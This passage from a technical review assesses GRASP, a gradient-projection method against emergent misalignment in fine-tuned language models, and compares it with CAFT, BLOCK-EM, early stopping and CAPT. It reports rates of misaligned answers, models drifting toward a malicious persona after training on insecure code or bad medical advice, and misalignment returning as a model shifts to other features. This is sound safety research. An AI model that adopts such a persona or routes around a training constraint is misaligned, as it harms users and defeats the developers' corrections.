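|u · u_S| |v · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖/(ᾱ√r_T) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N)).

A value of 1 means a perfect match. More examples shrink the last term, but only a more complex task or a more surprising trait can shrink the middle one. For example, if ᾱ is five times ‖μ_T‖ and the noise is negligible, the match is at least 0.9 for a task with 16 directions and at least 0.6 for a task with one.

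The proof bounds the largest singular value, which is the maximum of uᵀΔWv over all unit vectors u and v, in two ways. Ignoring noise, the trait's own vectors give a value of at least N(ᾱ − ‖μ_T‖/√r_T), so the maximum is at least that large. The actual top vectors give at most N(ᾱm + ‖μ_T‖/√r_T), where m is the match. Both bounds can hold only if m is close to 1.

### How much the projection removes

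According to the other theorem, the projection removes nearly all of the trait's gradient but at most a fraction of order 1/√r_T of the task's average gradient, where r_T is the number of task directions. That fraction is at most about a quarter with 16 task directions and about a tenth with 100.

The proof underestimates how much of the trait's gradient remains after the projection. It treats the remainder as proportional to 1 − m, where m is the match, but its length is proportional to √(1 − m²). When m is 0.9, the projection leaves 44 per cent of the gradient's length, not 10 per cent. The remainder still goes to zero as m approaches 1, so the theorem's conclusion holds in the limit, but an approximate match protects less well than the published bound suggests.

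The published singular values allow a rough check of the assumptions. In the medical experiment, the largest singular value was on average 2.3 times the second largest. If the largest represents the trait and the second largest represents the strongest part of the task, the theorem guarantees a match of only 1 − 2/2.3, or 0.13. The same calculation gives 0.29 for the political experiment and 0.71 for the best layer of the medical model. These are lower bounds, so the true match may be much closer, but the theory doesn't explain why the method works in a typical layer.

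### Three experiments

In the largest experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then asked it eight unrelated questions 100 times each and scored the answers under two protocols, one of which excludes incoherent answers. The task score is the percentage of vulnerable completions on 1,000 new coding prompts.

The main comparison is with concept-ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. CAFT removes chosen directions from the model's activations on every forward pass during training. One version finds candidate directions with principal component analysis (PCA), and the other with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents activations as a large set of features. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also combined their own gradient projection with a direction derived from labelled answers.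 All figures are percentages.

| | Misaligned, incoherent excluded | Misaligned, no exclusion | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| CAFT with SAE | 2.4 | – | 87.3 |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

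Most of the 59.1 per cent are probably incoherent answers, so 4.0 per cent is the better measure of misalignment. It is also close to the 4.7 per cent that Betley and colleagues found for this model.

GRASP removed all the measured misalignment but lowered the task score by 1.6 points. With 800 answers, a true misalignment rate of up to about 0.4 per cent could still produce no misaligned answers, so GRASP's lead over CAFT with PCA is small on this measure. Its lead on the task is larger but depends on the third epoch (pass through the data), since after two epochs its task score was between those of the two CAFT versions.

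In the medical experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7 to 0.5 per cent (from about 20 answers to about four). The model scored 2.28 out of 5 for following the style of the training data, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing GRASP's directions from activations during training, as CAFT does, left 1.3 per cent of answers misaligned but raised the style score to 2.85. Removing the directions only when the model answers reduced misalignment to 0.3 per cent, but the model refused 65 of 800 questions and its style score fell to 1.18.

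The political experiment used financial posts from Reddit, 70 per cent of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score for right-leaning answers on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, a drift of +0.137. GRASP reduced the drift to +0.061. A judge rated the substance of the model's financial advice at 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 without it. But the original model scored 1.69, so both kinds of fine-tuning made the advice worse, and the experiment does not show that GRASP preserved useful learning.

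GPT-4o had already labelled the confounder, political lean, for every post. Training only on neutral posts, or giving them more weight, would have been a natural comparison, since resampling did well in Tan and colleagues' benchmark.

### Evidence from related interventions

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues don't report a run that blocks random directions, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from choosing the right one. Nadaf ran such controls, with mixed results. He identified a persona subspace from the model's activations before fine-tuning, then projected it out of the activations throughout training on bad advice. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left 27.5 per cent. However, removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was trained to give.

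Projecting the same subspace out of the weight gradients barely changed misalignment, which was 26.6 per cent with the projection and 26.7 without it. GRASP also projects weight gradients, but it takes its directions from the weight change that fine-tuning produced, so the two results may not conflict. Nadaf tried a method closer to GRASP, blocking directions derived from the weight changes of three misaligned models, but this lowered misalignment only from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent. The two methods still differ in several ways, so a direct replication of GRASP with random controls would be more informative.

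Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, share GRASP's aim but act on features. They first identify SAE features that cause misalignment when strengthened and reduce it when weakened. For most of them, fine-tuning then adds the penalty

λ · max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is the feature's activation, z₀ its activation in the original model, and λ the penalty's strength. The model can keep using the feature as before, but using it more costs something. For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty applies in the other direction. Across six kinds of harmful training data, this reduced misalignment by 93 per cent and performance on the trained task by 4 per cent, both in relative terms.

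With longer training, the misalignment gradually returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the model had shifted to other features in the same layer. The labelled direction in the insecure-code experiment failed similarly: misalignment rose from 0.6 to 3.3 per cent between one and two epochs. Misalignment did not return with GRASP, but its longest run was three epochs.

### Where GRASP should fail

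If fine-tuning teaches a model a simple task, such as ending every answer with the same sentence, the task's gradient has few directions and each can be strong, so the largest singular value may belong to the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out that their bound becomes vacuous when the assumptions fail, but the algorithm still returns a direction and blocks it. They recommend inspecting the direction before blocking it, which requires someone to judge whether it represents an unwanted trait.

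A dataset can also contain several unwanted traits, and blocking one direction in each matrix would leave the other traits unblocked. Drake and Eberstadt derived persona directions from models trained on insecure code and on three kinds of bad advice. After they corrected for directions that activations share in general, the closest pair, code and medical advice, had a cosine similarity of only 0.27. Training on a dataset that combines the two would probably require blocking at least two directions.

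Gilligan-Lee and colleagues extend the method to k directions, choosing k where the singular values drop most sharply. This requires even the weakest part of the trait to stand out from the task and the noise. The extended theorem also assumes that the parts occur in fixed proportions in every example, so it doesn't directly cover unrelated traits that appear in different examples.

A trait is hardest to separate from a task when it is part of the task, as in giving harmful medical advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that misalignment from medical data emerged early and could not be separated from learning the task. With insecure code, the model learned the task first, so stopping early prevented the misalignment. In most cases, early stopping avoided misalignment completely and kept over 90 per cent of task performance. Early stopping needs no second training run, so it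 would be a useful baseline for GRASP.

When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24 to 50 per cent. They suggest that the optimiser compensated by moving the model further towards the persona. This need not happen with GRASP, which only removes a component, whereas steering adds a fixed push.

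### Replacing events with random letters

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) presents CAPT, a method that changes the text instead of the gradients. It addresses reasoning questions where familiar wording can suggest an answer regardless of the logic. For example, a model that has often read about smoking and lung cancer may rely on that association even when the question states different facts.

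In their graph, event wording E and logical structure S both shape the question X, but only S determines the correct answer Y. Pre-training adds a hidden factor U that links wording to answers. CAPT has two steps:

1. In event estimation, GPT-4o-mini identifies the events in a question, guided by two or three examples.
2. In event intervention, the method replaces each event with a randomly chosen capital letter, both in training and at test time.

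A question about whether a husband setting the alarm makes it more likely to ring becomes a question about whether K = 1 makes R = 1 more likely. The probabilities and causal relations stay the same.

CAPT blocks the path through event wording, so Gui and Ji compare it to backdoor adjustment. It works more like a randomised experiment, though, because it doesn't average over different wordings. The letters are independent of the logic, so no association is left to adjust for. When Gui and Ji assigned letters in alphabetical order instead, the model learned faster at first but ended up clearly less accurate, which supports randomising them.

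The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on PrOntoQA, a test of logical deduction, and CLadder, a set of formal questions about cause and effect. The questions used familiar events, events swapped to contradict common sense, or nonsense words. The table shows percentage accuracy for models trained to write out their reasoning. "Most data" means 90 per cent of the dataset.

| | PrOntoQA, familiar | PrOntoQA, swapped | PrOntoQA, nonsense | CLadder, familiar | CLadder, swapped | CLadder, nonsense |
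|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, ordinary | 99.50 | 70.75 | 79.00 | 67.98 | 68.85 | 62.70 |
| 100 examples, CAPT | 87.50 | 82.50 | 81.00 | 75.96 | 77.98 | 69.43 |
| Most data, ordinary | 100.00 | 74.00 | 83.75 | 95.38 | 95.67 | 88.09 |
| Most data, CAPT | 99.50 | 93.00 | 96.75 | 93.08 | 94.62 | 88.57 |

On PrOntoQA, CAPT greatly improved accuracy on swapped events, even when models were fine-tuned on most of the data. With 100 examples, it lowered accuracy on familiar events by 12 points, although Gui and Ji describe such losses as consistently within 3 per cent. On CLadder, it helped with 100 examples but made little difference with most of the data. The original wording probably misled models less there, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well on swapped events as on familiar ones.

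With 100 examples, the small model also beat GPT-4o on swapped events in both tests, but GPT-4o-mini had already rewritten the small model's questions. CAPT requires a factor that can be cleanly removed from the text, such as event names. A malicious persona doesn't meet this requirement because it is spread throughout the code and has no words to replace.

### Averaging, deleting and stopping new reliance

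The methods differ in what they do when a factor is sometimes useful. Suppose a model gives a villain's persona a weight of 0.30 when someone requests a villain's speech, 0.001 when someone asks about taxes, and 0.01 on average over all prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code raises the weight for both requests. The other rows show the ideal result of each aim.

| | Villain's speech | Tax question |
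|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Averaging over personas | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Deleting the persona | 0 | 0 |
| Stopping new reliance | 0.30 | 0.001 |

Backdoor adjustment averages over the persona, giving it the same weight for every prompt, which would spoil the speech and slightly increase the risk on the tax question. Deleting the persona removes the risk but also the model's ability to write villains. Preventing fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on the persona preserves its original tendency to use the persona where appropriate.

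CAFT, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues criticise for deleting the factor, does so only during training. Drake and Eberstadt note that Casademunt and colleagues tested their models with the ablation switched off, so the finished model can use the direction again. CAFT only prevents the model from learning to use it for the new task. "Deletion" more accurately describes ablation at answer time, which did remove much of the medical model's trained behaviour.

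No one has tested whether GRASP preserves legitimate uses of a persona, and Nadaf's closest experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does. Blocking the directions derived from misaligned models reduced a score for the ability to portray a bad character on request from 9.31 to 3.50, while blocking random directions gave a score of 9.56.

Preventing new reliance during fine-tuning would not help a classifier that recognises dogs by their heads, because that reliance comes from pre-training. GRASP could also prevent such a model from learning. In the hypothetical classifier that responded a tenth as strongly to bodies as to heads, every gradient from a whole dog pointed in the same direction, with ten parts head to one part body. GRASP would identify that direction as the unwanted trait and remove the entire gradient.
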